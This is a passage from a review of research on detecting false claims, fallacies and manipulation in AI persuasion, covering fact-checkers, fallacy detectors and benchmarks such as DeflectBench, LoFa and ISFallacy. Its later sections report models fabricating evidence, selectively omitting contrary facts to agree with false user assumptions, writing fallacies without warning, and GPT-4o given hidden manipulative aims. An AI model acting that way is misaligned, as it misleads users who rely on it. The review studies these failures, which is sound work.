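| EAVer (2026) | 74.1 | 35.9% | 3 |

Even EAVer caught only 64 percent of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did well on this test set without searching, but on a second set it accepted 69 percent of the unsupported claims. The persuasion studies used other checkers, so these rates do not apply directly to them, and an unsupported claim is not always false. Still, the rates suggest that the second row of the earlier table, with a catch rate of 60 percent, is more realistic than the first.

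### What length adds

Some claims in a long conversation can't be understood on their own. If a model writes "turnout there was 62 percent", a checker needs to know that "there" means the East of Velmark and that the figure covers only 16- and 17-year-olds. Hackenburg's team asked for self-contained claims but had GPT-4o extract them from one message at a time. If the region was named only in an earlier message, GPT-4o had to guess it or leave it out. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two systems for this problem. DnDScore rewrites claims so that they can be understood without context, and VeriFact adds related facts to claims before checking them.

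Models also repeat claims, so a false statistic that appears in four messages can count as four false claims if researchers extract claims from each message separately. This raises both the number of claims and the share that are false, although the user has seen only one piece of misinformation. But hearing a claim again may make it more convincing, so it isn't obvious that repeats should count only once. Researchers can report the figures both with and without repeats.

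Repetition wastes searches as well. In a separate efficiency test, Zheng and colleagues found that earlier checkers made between 36 and 104 searches per answer, and 24 to 67 percent of the links they retrieved were repeats. EAVer needed 3.4 searches per answer. It groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when it is unsure of a claim in the group, and writes a short summary of the evidence that it can reuse.

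Another problem is that a cited source may exist but not support the claim. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, and wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's designers had in fact required answers that do not change over time. A checker that only confirms that the paper exists would pass this claim.

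SAFE is prone to such mistakes because it reads the short snippets on a search results page instead of the documents. It can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Fan's team built a checker that opens web pages and PDFs, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and decides separately whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Its verdicts matched the two students' agreed labels 97.0 percent of the time on existence and 87.9 percent on support, compared with 94.0 and 81.8 percent for SAFE. The students agreed with each other on support 92.5 percent of the time, so the checker could still improve.

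The distinction mattered when Fan's team tested models on 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. They told the models to cite sources for factual claims, except in programming, where the checker looked for invented software packages and functions. Even with web search, about 30 percent of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, failed the check. The questions were deliberately difficult and none concerned politics, so this figure does not estimate the failure rate in political debate. But a model arguing about politics can misuse a real report in the same way, and web search does not prevent it.

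Finally, a model may build on its own earlier errors. In a longer conversation about Velmark, the model might invent the study of 4,000 teenagers in its second message and argue in its fifth that the age limit is arbitrary because teenagers understand party programmes as well as adults. An ordinary claim check would find two false claims but miss the link between them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) prompts a model to read the whole conversation and find the earliest turn with an error. The model quotes each false passage, labels it as a root error or a consequence, and traces each consequence to its root. This shows which correction would remove the most errors.

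Accuracy can fall or rise as a conversation gets longer. Fan's team found more unsupported claims in later turns and attributed the increase to errors carried over from earlier turns. In the US election experiment, the accuracy rating rose by about 5.6 points per turn over four turns, mostly because the messages supporting Trump started low and improved.

### Could the checkers be politically biased?

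Checkers and persuaders are often similar models, trained on much of the same text. If both have learned the same false statistic, the checker may rate it as accurate. A web search reduces this risk, but both may still find the same unreliable page. Hackenburg's team used one version of GPT-4o to check claims made by other versions. In the US election experiment, the persuading system combined GPT-4o with Perplexity, and Perplexity also did the checking. That system's opening messages averaged 66 for accuracy, against 62 for the best of 12 other models that Lin's team tested later. Its search tool may have made it more accurate, or the checker may have scored its claims higher because they came from sources the checker would also find.

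Political leaning in the checker is a different problem, because it can make one of two equally accurate sides look less accurate. Suppose that 20 percent of each side's claims are false and the checker catches 85 percent of them. If it also wrongly flags 10 percent of one side's true claims and 20 percent of the other's, it will rate 25 percent of the first side's claims as false and 33 percent of the second's.

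*IssueBench* (2025) provides weak evidence that models may be biased when they check facts. It compared the positions that models take when they help people write with the opinions of US voters. On 10 issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, mostly in a progressive direction. The evidence is weak because a model with a progressive view of same-sex marriage can still look up an unemployment figure correctly.

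In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 to write passages for and against various claims, for use in fact-checking. It refused to support some potentially harmful claims, including claims about Trump, but readily wrote against them. A checker that gathered evidence this way would have material for only one side of those claims. Without outside information, Llama answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of the claims, so it was often cautious rather than partisan.

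A checker that searches the web may also reflect the political leanings of the sites it finds. *FACTors* (2025) used an automatic classifier to estimate the political leaning of fact-checking organizations from their reports, and it classified more of them as left-leaning than right-leaning. The researchers do not treat this as decisive, because the classifier makes mistakes. A left-leaning style or choice of topics also would not make an organization's verdicts wrong.

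Lin's team tested their checker for political bias because it had rated arguments for Trump as less accurate than arguments for Kamala Harris. They showed 80 of its evaluations to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, with about 20 people judging each one. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement with the evaluations was 4.37, and every evaluation averaged above the midpoint of 3.5. They conclude that nobody can dismiss the difference in accuracy as a product of biased checking.

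That conclusion is too strong. The lowest average was 3.63, barely above the midpoint, and an average across both parties can stay above the midpoint even if most members of one party disagree. People also saw the checker's verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have influenced them. Lin's team found the same gap between the candidates in messages from the 12 other models, but a Perplexity model rated all of those messages too. The gap is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one persuading model, but it could still come from a bias in the checker.

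The risk is smaller for the main comparisons in Hackenburg's study. The study used a politically balanced set of issues and assigned prompts to models at random, so a checker that was harsher on one side would affect every prompt about equally. For comparisons between parties or candidates, a better test would have professionals with different political views rate a sample of claims from both sides without seeing the checker's scores. Researchers could then compare how often the checker wrongly flags true claims on each side.

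## How fallacies and misleading selection are detected

Fallacies are harder to catch than false figures because the facts can all be right. A fact-checker can look up a turnout figure for the East of Velmark. But in "Unemployment fell after we scrapped the petrol tax, so scrapping it created jobs", a detector has to judge whether the first claim supports the second.

Misleading selection is even harder to detect, because the text may contain no sign of it. To catch the one-sided use of Velmark's turnout figures, a detector would have to find the missing result from the West and decide that it would change what a reader concludes.

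### Learning from labelled examples

Most fallacy detectors learn from passages that people have labelled. One such collection, ElecDeb60to20, covers 44 televised US presidential debates between 1960 and 2020. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,744 fallacious passages of six types in the collection. Appeals to emotion make up 58 percent, false causes 7 percent, and slippery slopes, which predict an extreme outcome from a small step, 4 percent. The six types do not include straw men, equivocation or selective evidence, so a detector trained on these debates has no label for them.

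Researchers usually score detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real fallacies it flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a debate contains 20 fallacies and a detector flags 25 passages, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 60 percent (15 of 25), its recall is 75 percent (15 of 20), and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each type of fallacy, so rare types count as much as common ones. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) uses a debate test set in which 62.5 percent of the examples are appeals to emotion. A program that always answered "appeal to emotion" would be right 62.5 percent of the time on this set, but its macro-F1 would be only 13.

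The detector in *DISPUTool 3.0* marks where each fallacy begins and ends. It builds on BERT, a 2018 language model that analyses text instead of writing it. During training, the detector also learns to identify claims and premises, to tell which of them support or attack each other, and to label parts of speech. These extra tasks helped only a little. The detector's macro-F1 was 73.9, compared with 70.9 for plain BERT.

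CoCoLoFa is a 2024 collection of 7,706 comments on news stories, labeled for eight types of fallacy. Crowd workers wrote the comments with help from a language model. Detectors trained on this collection reach an F1 of about 86 at separating its fallacious comments from its sound ones, but they do much worse on other text. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested one on 300 arguments, half of them sound and most of them from Reddit. It flagged 64 percent of the sound arguments as fallacious. In one of these, the writer said that studies show exercise is good for the heart, and "therefore" they should go to the gym more often. The detector had apparently learned to treat words such as "studies" and "therefore" as signs of a fallacy. Singh chose many of the sound arguments because they contained such words,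 so the error rate on ordinary comments may be lower.

Singh then added 703 pairs of similarly worded arguments to the training data, with one sound and one fallacious argument in each pair. For example, the sound argument is that a plant died because it got no sunlight for two weeks, and the fallacious one is that it died because someone had played rock music near it. With these pairs, the share of sound arguments that the detector wrongly flagged fell to 26.7 percent, and it still caught 95 percent of the fallacies. Even with this improvement, if only 100 of 1,000 arguments in a debate were fallacious, the detector would flag about 95 of them along with 240 sound arguments, so roughly 70 percent of its flags would be wrong.

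### Giving a language model definitions and counterarguments

A large language model can label fallacies without special training. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a list of fallacy types, with or without definitions, and asked which type a passage contained. They compared it with T5, a smaller model they trained on labelled examples. Papadopulos and colleagues later tested more elaborate prompts on several models, including o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

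| Test set | GPT-4, simple prompt (2024) | T5, trained (2024) | o4-mini, names of types only (2026) | o4-mini, best prompt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching examples (LOGIC) | 50.4 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 68.9 |
| US presidential debates | 42.3 | 62.4 | 50.8 | 72.3 |
| Reddit comments | 79.1 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 84.5 |

The debate scores from the two years are not strictly comparable, because Pan and colleagues left out slogans and used a different version of the collection. Still, a general model with a good prompt now does about as well as a model trained for the task.

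Definitions of the fallacies raised o4-mini's score on the debates only slightly, from 50.8 to 54.7. Templates of typical fallacious reasoning, such as "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven", raised it to 56.3. The largest gain came when Papadopulos and colleagues showed the model, for each passage, the labelled example of every fallacy type that was closest in meaning and wording. This alone raised the score to 70.4. Because the examples are chosen by similarity and most of the debate fallacies are appeals to emotion, the model may be recognizing emotional campaign language more than faulty reasoning.

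Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) have the model argue against a passage before classifying it, using prompts that include a counterargument, an explanation of the passage's reasoning and the speaker's goal. In the petrol tax example, a counterargument might be that unemployment was already falling before the tax ended, which points to a false cause. The explanations helped most. Papadopulos and colleagues list a macro-F1 of only 37.0 for this method on LOGIC, well below the scores for their own prompts. *Follow My Lead* (2025) breaks each fallacy's definition into a series of yes-or-no questions and reports substantial gains for models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

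The wording of a prompt can matter more than the size of the model. When Singh's prompt briefly defined the labels "VALID" and "FALLACY" and asked Llama-3.1-8B to assign one to each argument, the model wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of the sound arguments. When the prompt was "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", it wrongly flagged 54 percent. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the error rate rose from 18.7 percent with the first prompt to 74 percent with the second. A user who suspects a chatbot of bad reasoning would probably use the second prompt.

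Most of these scores also come from an easier task than detection, because every passage in LOGIC and in the debate test sets contains a fallacy and the model only has to name it. A high score on that task does not guarantee that a model can find fallacies. Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, gave GPT-4o and o1 whole documents, divided into clauses, and asked for one of 25 fallacy labels or "none" for each clause. The three test documents contained 14 fallacies, of which GPT-4o labelled one correctly and o1 labelled three. When clauses that both the model and the human labellers considered sound were left out, the models' F1 scores were 5 and 8, while three trained people scored between 59 and 73. Fourteen fallacies make a very small test, and both models date from 2024, so current models may do much better.

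Some types of fallacy are also much harder to detect than others. Papadopulos and colleagues found that models did best on fallacies with a recognizable form, such as circular reasoning, and considerably worse on those that depend on meaning, such as red herrings. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini to match arguments to templates, it identified no cases of equivocation.

Some labels scored as wrong are still reasonable. In one LOGIC example, a doctor defends a drug because it has been standard practice in the department for years. The dataset calls this an appeal to irrelevant authority, but o4-mini chose an appeal to popularity, which is also reasonable. The model's first choice matched the official answer 66.7 percent of the time. When it could name five candidate templates, one of them matched 88.5 percent of the time.

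### How far people agree

If people cannot agree on what counts as a fallacy, a detector's score is hard to interpret. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 percent of clauses as fallacious. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82 percent, because most clauses would get no mark from either of them. If they actually agree on 91 percent, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.5.

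Blodgett and colleagues raised agreement by writing strict linguistic tests for each type of fallacy. A passage counts as a slippery slope, for example, only if it describes two intentional events and presents the later one as a more extreme version of the earlier one and as its indirect result. One example is a warning that if people are allowed to keep cats, somebody will eventually keep an alligator. Three people with training in linguistics spent two weeks learning the tests, then worked through 194 clauses separately. Kappa for each pair ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. Much of that agreement was on clauses with no fallacy, and kappa fell to between 0.47 and 0.72 when the researchers left out the clauses that both people in a pair had judged sound.

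People agreed far less when they judged AI answers for "bullshit" such as paltering and empty rhetoric. In two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with many raters, was between 0.03 and 0.18, which is barely above chance. The model judge in that research matched the majority verdict 70 to 90 percent of the time, but a majority is a weak standard when people agree so little. The judge matched the majority every time on answers where at least 80 percent of participants agreed.

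The comparison is not quite fair, because the linguists had training and looked for different things. The strict tests that make labels reliable can also exclude some of the most misleading arguments. Blodgett's team dropped the ordinary straw man label because labellers would have to know what the opponent believes, and kept only a narrower version that needs little outside knowledge. Selective evidence also requires outside knowledge, because labellers have to know what the writer left out.

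### Rebuilding the step from a study to a false conclusion

Work on misrepresented science deals with this problem by putting the source next to the argument. Missci, a dataset that Max Glockner and colleagues published in 2024, contains inaccurate claims that cite real studies. Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, describe its scheme. Each argument has an accurate premise p from the study, an inaccurate claim c, and an unstated faulty premise f that connects them:

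p does not support c, but p and f together do

One claim in the dataset is that immunity to COVID-19 probably lasts for years. Its premise, which is accurate, is that several types of immune cell remained detectable in the blood of people who had recovered. To reach the claim from this premise, a reader has to assume something like "cells that are detectable now will go on protecting people for years". Once someone writes that assumption down, it is easy to question by asking how long the study followed its patients and whether it measured protection or only the presence of cells.

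The same method works on the Velmark trials. The accurate premise is that turnout in the East was higher among 16- and 17-year-olds than among people aged 18 to 24. The conclusion is that the trials favour a lower voting age. The faulty premise is that the East is typical, and a checker who identifies it knows to look for other trials.

Missci sorts faulty premises into nine types. The most common is the fallacy of exclusion, which means leaving out relevant evidence and accounts for 125 of the 454 examples in the test set. Poliakov and Shvai trained small models to recognize all nine. For each of Missci's development arguments, they retrieved passages from the cited study and had GPT-5 invent further faulty premises based on them. Training on this material raised Mistral Small 3.2's macro-F1 from 55.3 to 71.8, above the 64.9 that GPT-4 scored in 2024. In a control run with another model,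 they replaced the invented text with meaningless filler, and the model scored slightly lower than it had without training, so the gain came from the content of the examples and not just their format.

On the fallacy of exclusion, Llama 2 13B improved from 11 to 95, but this does not show that it can detect selective evidence unaided. The model was given the claim, the accurate premise, the relevant passage of the study and the faulty premise, and only had to name the type of fallacy. A later version of Missci also requires models to find the relevant passage in the study. That is closer to real detection, although the search is still limited to one document.

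The evidence missing from a political conversation could come from any source, and a detector would have to separate the few omissions that mislead from the many that are harmless. No one appears to have tested a method for doing this in political conversations. A fact-checker with web search could in principle look for contrary results, but the checkers in the large persuasion experiments rated only the accuracy of what a model had written.

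### A fallacy spread over six turns

Some fallacies exist only across several messages. Suppose Velmark's island ferry company pays no fuel tax, and a user who wants to keep this exemption asks a model to argue against it. The model writes that no profitable company should receive a subsidy, using "subsidy" to mean a cash payment from the treasury, and the user agrees. The model then writes that economists often count tax exemptions as subsidies, because they also leave the treasury with less money. The user accepts that the ferry company gets a subsidy in this sense. In the sixth turn, the model writes that the company is profitable and that the user has already rejected subsidies for profitable companies, so the user should want the ferry to pay fuel tax.

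This exchange equivocates on the word "subsidy", which meant a cash payment when the user accepted the general rule but includes tax exemptions by the time the model applies it. Every factual claim in the exchange could still be true, and no message contains a fallacy on its own. The last message looks like a valid argument because it applies a general rule to a particular case.

A record of each side's commitments makes the change visible. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed such a record in his 1970 book *Fallacies* and called it a commitment store.

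| Turn | Who | What they commit to | What "subsidy" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | The ferry's tax exemption should stay. | (not used) |
| 2 | Model | No profitable company should get a subsidy. | A cash payment |
| 3 | User | No profitable company should get a subsidy. | A cash payment |
| 4 | Model | A tax exemption is a subsidy. | A payment or a tax exemption |
| 5 | User | The ferry company gets a subsidy. | A payment or a tax exemption |
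| 6 | Model | By the user's own rule, the ferry should pay fuel tax. | A cash payment in the rule, but an exemption in the ferry's case |

A checker tests the last step by replacing the word with its recorded meaning. The user's rule becomes "no profitable company should get a cash payment from the treasury", and the fact about the ferry becomes "the company has a tax exemption". The conclusion no longer follows, because it needs a rule that no profitable company should get a tax exemption, which the user has never accepted.

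The model's fault was treating the question as already settled. The user might accept the wider rule if the model asked, perhaps because both kinds of help cost the treasury money. The model's fault doesn't prove that the exemption is a good policy.

The same record would help detect straw men. Blodgett's labellers could not know an opponent's real position from a single article, but in a conversation the other side has usually stated it. A checker could compare the position the model attacks with the one in the user's messages.

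Software for this would have to extract each side's claims, note which ones the other side accepts or withdraws, record what important words mean, and recheck any argument that relies on an earlier commitment. Each step can go wrong. "Fair enough" may mean agreement or politeness, and people change their minds without saying so. GPT-4.1-mini failed to judge whether a word had kept its meaning, even in short texts. No one appears to have tested such a system for detecting fallacies in long political conversations. The labelled collections offer little material for such a test because they consist mainly of short passages, and Blodgett's documents each have a single author. Researchers could create some by writing pairs of conversations that differ only in whether a key word keeps its meaning, much as Singh did with single arguments.

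### Following a conversation turn by turn

Evaluations of chatbots usually score either a single turn or a whole conversation, as *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) points out. Some newer methods follow a conversation as it develops, but they track persuasion instead of reasoning.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used linear probes. As a language model reads a text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small formula that estimates something from these numbers. For a yes-or-no question, it can be written as

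probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w gives a weight to each number in the list, and b is a constant. The researchers learned the weights from about 100 invented conversations for each answer. They had Llama-3.2-3B read other conversations and applied the probe after every turn. This is much cheaper than asking a model a new question each time.

In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the probe was most accurate around the middle, when people usually said whether they would give. In one failed attempt, its estimate of persuasion dropped sharply when the listener wrote, "I just can't see doing that". It rose again at "Have a nice day!", so the probe had misclassified politeness as persuasion. Another probe labelled appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility. But "logical" only means that the speaker offered reasons,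 so the ferry argument would qualify. A human labeller and a GPT-4 model agreed poorly on these labels, with a kappa of 0.33.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) examines whether scores from manipulation detectors predict how much people's beliefs change. In the experiment, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conversations had a hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then applied prompts from existing detectors to the transcripts. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Scores for truthfulness, deception and manipulative tactics had correlations close to zero. The detectors may still identify manipulation correctly,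 because honest messages can also change beliefs and manipulative ones don't always do so.

Four language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict people's final ratings from the transcript and the initial rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But GPT-4o, the best of them, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Ratings changed by an average of just under 16 points in either direction, so predicting no change for anyone would have been nearly as accurate. The models also read the whole conversation before answering, so this method doesn't show which message changed a person's rating.

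In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. About half of the participants in the analysis changed their ratings by only around 4 points out of 100. The others moved by about 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved partway back. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would not have shown this pattern. However, the researchers acknowledge that asking so often may have influenced the answers.

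They also built a simulated listener whose beliefs are stored in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements that each have a probability. For instance, a higher probability that short videos reduce attention spans raises the probability that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments and judges which beliefs each one supports or undermines, and how strongly. The program then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that matches them.

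The Bayesian listener was harder to fool than a language model that simply played the role of a listener. One test used a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, one ordinary simulated listener started with a belief of 0.03 that governments should have the right to censor the internet. It then heard repeatedly that the statement was false, which it already believed, and its belief in the statement rose to 0.92. On average, repetition moved ordinary simulated listeners more than GPT-5's real arguments did, but it moved the Bayesian listener less. The evidence that the Bayesian listener matches particular people is weaker. Its average error in reproducing their beliefs was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for both ordinary versions.

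The network records how one belief supports another, so its general form is suitable for following an argument. But Moore and colleagues designed it to imitate how people change their minds, including how they respond to weak arguments. Applied to the ferry conversation, it could show the user's support for the exemption falling in the sixth turn, but not that the model had lowered that support by changing the meaning of "subsidy".

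## Tests of how models produce and respond to bad arguments

Researchers can study bad arguments without a human audience. They can ask a model to write a fallacy and count how often it refuses, ask it a question that contains a false assumption, or give it bad arguments and see whether it changes its position. These tests don't show whether an argument would change a voter's mind, but they are easy to repeat thousands of times with controlled wording.

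### Asking for a fallacy

In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to dodge claims with whataboutism, a personal attack or a red herring. Of the 80 claims, 20 were true, 20 widely accepted, 20 contested and 20 false. They ranged from "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" to "The United States should abolish the Electoral College". Each model answered 15 differently worded requests about every claim, five times each, which produced 23,990 usable answers. Two smaller models judged the answers.

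| Model | Refused | Complied and named the fallacy | Complied with no label or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 refused about equally often, but GPT-5.5 was far more likely to provide a fallacy with no warning. In about a quarter of its answers, Claude added disclaimers strong enough to undercut the fallacy. Warnings help someone who reads the whole answer but do little to restrain a user who wants to publish the fallacy, because the user can delete them in seconds.

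The wording of the request affected refusals far more than the claim did. Average refusal rates for individual claims ranged only from 19.3 to 30.3 percent, but rewording the requests for the same 80 claims changed GPT-5.5's refusal rate by nearly 100 percentage points. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused more often when the user said they intended to manipulate someone, while the other two models' refusal rates hardly changed. The wording also affected how often the models named the fallacy. Under the wording that led to the fewest refusals, all four models named it in at least 89 percent of their answers.

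Refusal rates vary little across claims partly because they are averaged over four models, two of which refused almost nothing. Claude refused 54.3 percent of requests about true claims and 38.7 percent of those about contested ones. Kanke describes this as the inverse of what a content-only filter would do. The pattern is defensible, though, because helping someone dodge an established fact is arguably worse than helping them dodge an opinion. Claude gave roughly that reason in eight answers, once declining to deflect from a claim "because it's actually true".

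Kanke also reports, probably mistakenly, that when Claude and GPT-5.5 complied, they substituted a different fallacy about half the time. This claim is based on the requested fallacy appearing in 52.7 percent of Claude's answers and 42.2 percent of GPT-5.5's. But the refusal rates imply that the two models accepted only about 53 and 42 percent of these requests, so they seem to have written the requested fallacy nearly every time they agreed to write one.

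No person checked the judges' labels. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals (a kappa of 0.97) but much less on which disclaimers were substantial (0.45). Each test was a single request, so it is unknown whether a model that refused at first would have complied later in a conversation. Newer models have superseded all four.

### Questions that assume something false

Users are more likely to want help with an argument that starts from a false belief than to ask for a fallacy by name, which few do.

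Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and presented each one to models in five ways. For the false claim that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, the mildest version would ask whether it is true. Stronger versions would assume it is true, and the strongest would demand an article that proves it, with sources.

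The study tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a reasoning trace) before they answer. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false assumptions, and 37 to 70 percent when the requests were most forceful.

Reasoning also made the models more decisive, which lowered some models' accuracy on claims with mixed evidence, where the right answer was neutral. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on these claims fell from 25.7 to 7.9 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 18.5 to 5.0 percent. Of the claims in this test, mixed ones are the most like political disputes, so the gain in overall accuracy may not carry over to politics.

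Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In about 103 of them (43 percent), the reasoning trace showed the model choosing only supportive information, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. Such cases would make up a much smaller share of all the models' answers, since the models often challenged the false claim. The 43 percent also isn't the rate among failures as they naturally occur, because the researchers drew equal numbers of failures from each of four strengths of assumption.

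Of the 240 answers, 29 (about 12 percent) contained fabricated evidence. Nearly all of these responded to a request for an article or a demand for sources. Such requests made up half of the sample, so close to a quarter of the answers to them contained fabricated evidence.

The models expressed doubt in 57 percent of the traces, but in most of those cases they then made small errors while assembling support for the claim and built on those errors. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that a model treats agreement as the outcome the user wants, which fits the account of training on human ratings.

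They call the selective use of evidence deceptive. That is a little harsh for some of the requests, because a user who asks for an article supporting a claim has asked for a one-sided text. But such a request doesn't excuse fabricating evidence or misrepresenting facts. The 43 percent figure combines misrepresentation with omission, so it can't show how often the models misled using only true statements. A trace may also leave out some of what shaped the model's answer.

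### Arguing a model out of its answer

*How Susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test called LOGICOM, in which one model had up to ten rounds to talk another into accepting a claim. The persuader argued each side of 100 debatable topics, such as whether declawing cats should be legal. In some debates, a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies. GPT-3.5 accepted 37 percent of claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29 percent when it argued normally. For GPT-4 the figures were 67 and 37 percent.

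The paper's summary says that fallacies convinced the two models 41 and 69 percent more often, but the shares just given work out to 28 and 81 percent more often. The instructions for the helper also listed "false information" among the fallacies it could use, so the experiment cannot separate bad reasoning from invented facts. On topics that have no right answer, a change of mind is not necessarily an error. LOGICOM is now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers ran it in July and August 2023 and tested only these two models.

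LoFa, the 2026 benchmark by Shen and colleagues, uses only questions with a known answer. It also checks that a model has an answer to lose before anyone argues with it:

1. The researchers ask a question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. If the model gets it wrong, the trial ends.
2. They state the false answer without any argument. If the model accepts it, the trial ends, because the model would have given way to a bare assertion.
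3. They present a fallacious argument for the same false answer, then ask the original question again.
4. If the model has not switched to the false answer, they try another argument, up to three in all.

The score after k arguments is

LFR@k = valid trials without a wrong answer after k arguments / all valid trials

where a valid trial is one that passed the first two steps. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, and 150 of those trials survive the bare assertion. If the model avoids the false answer in 120 of them after three arguments, LFR@3 is 120/150, or 80 percent. An expression of uncertainty counts as resistance.

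The table gives LFR@3 for four of the ten fallacies, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 26% | 29% | 80% | 87% |
| Straw man | 44% | 57% | 78% | 85% |
| Appeal to authority | 59% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Circular reasoning | 77% | 93% | 89% | 93% |

Larger Llama models generally resisted fallacies better, but a fiftyfold increase in size barely helped against equivocation, the fallacy involving the word "subsidy" in the ferry conversation.

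Shen and colleagues also report that GPT-4 defers to authority, resisting such arguments only 39.2 percent of the time on one set of questions. Appeals to authority were its weakest point, but the weakness was less severe on the other three sets, where it resisted them 71 to 79 percent of the time. On the set with the 39.2 percent figure, prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points but slightly reduced its resistance to appeals to authority.

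As in LOGICOM, invented facts make it hard to tell how much the fallacies themselves persuaded the models. The models that wrote LoFa's arguments received forged evidence along with true facts. LoFa did not test equally long arguments that used the forged evidence without a fallacy, so a model that gave way may have believed the evidence rather than been swayed by the fallacy. The differences between fallacies are more informative than the absolute scores, because the models wrote all ten kinds of argument from the same material for each question.

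A model that never changed its answer would score 100 percent on LoFa, even if it ignored users who were right. A fuller test would include sound corrections of wrong answers. Training can make models more resistant to misleading persuasion. Tan, Chin and Liu (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, report that training raised accuracy under such persuasion from 4.21 to 76.54 percent on safety questions.

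### Noticing a fallacy without being asked

A model can keep its answer without identifying the flaw in the argument against it. *Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ISFallacy, a set of Chinese scenarios that test whether models notice fallacies unprompted. The model plays a character in a conversation, and another character uses a fallacy on it. After the model replies, an interviewer posing as a close friend asks what the character would do and why. This question lets the model voice criticism it may have held back out of politeness.

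In one scenario, a character argues that high schools should teach philosophy, and an opponent answers that people without a philosophical education can hardly judge the question. The model defended the proposal only by repeating the advantages of philosophy. It did not point out that the opponent had attacked the character's education rather than the proposal.

On average, the five models showed awareness of the fallacy in 34.2 percent of scenarios, leaving out unclear cases. Niu and colleagues contrast this with an average score of 88.5 when they asked the models directly whether a text contained a fallacy. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 88.5 is an F1 score and the published figures imply that every text in the direct test contained a fallacy. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100. The share of fallacies that the models recognized in the direct test is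 a fairer comparison.

| Model | Recognized when asked | Noticed in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.3% | 27.1% |
| GLM-4 | 59.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.9% | 52.7% |

The first column averages 80.5 percent, so a large gap remains. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the group, did best in conversation. Models detected fewer fallacies in cooperative scenes than in conflicts, and appeals to emotion were the hardest to detect.

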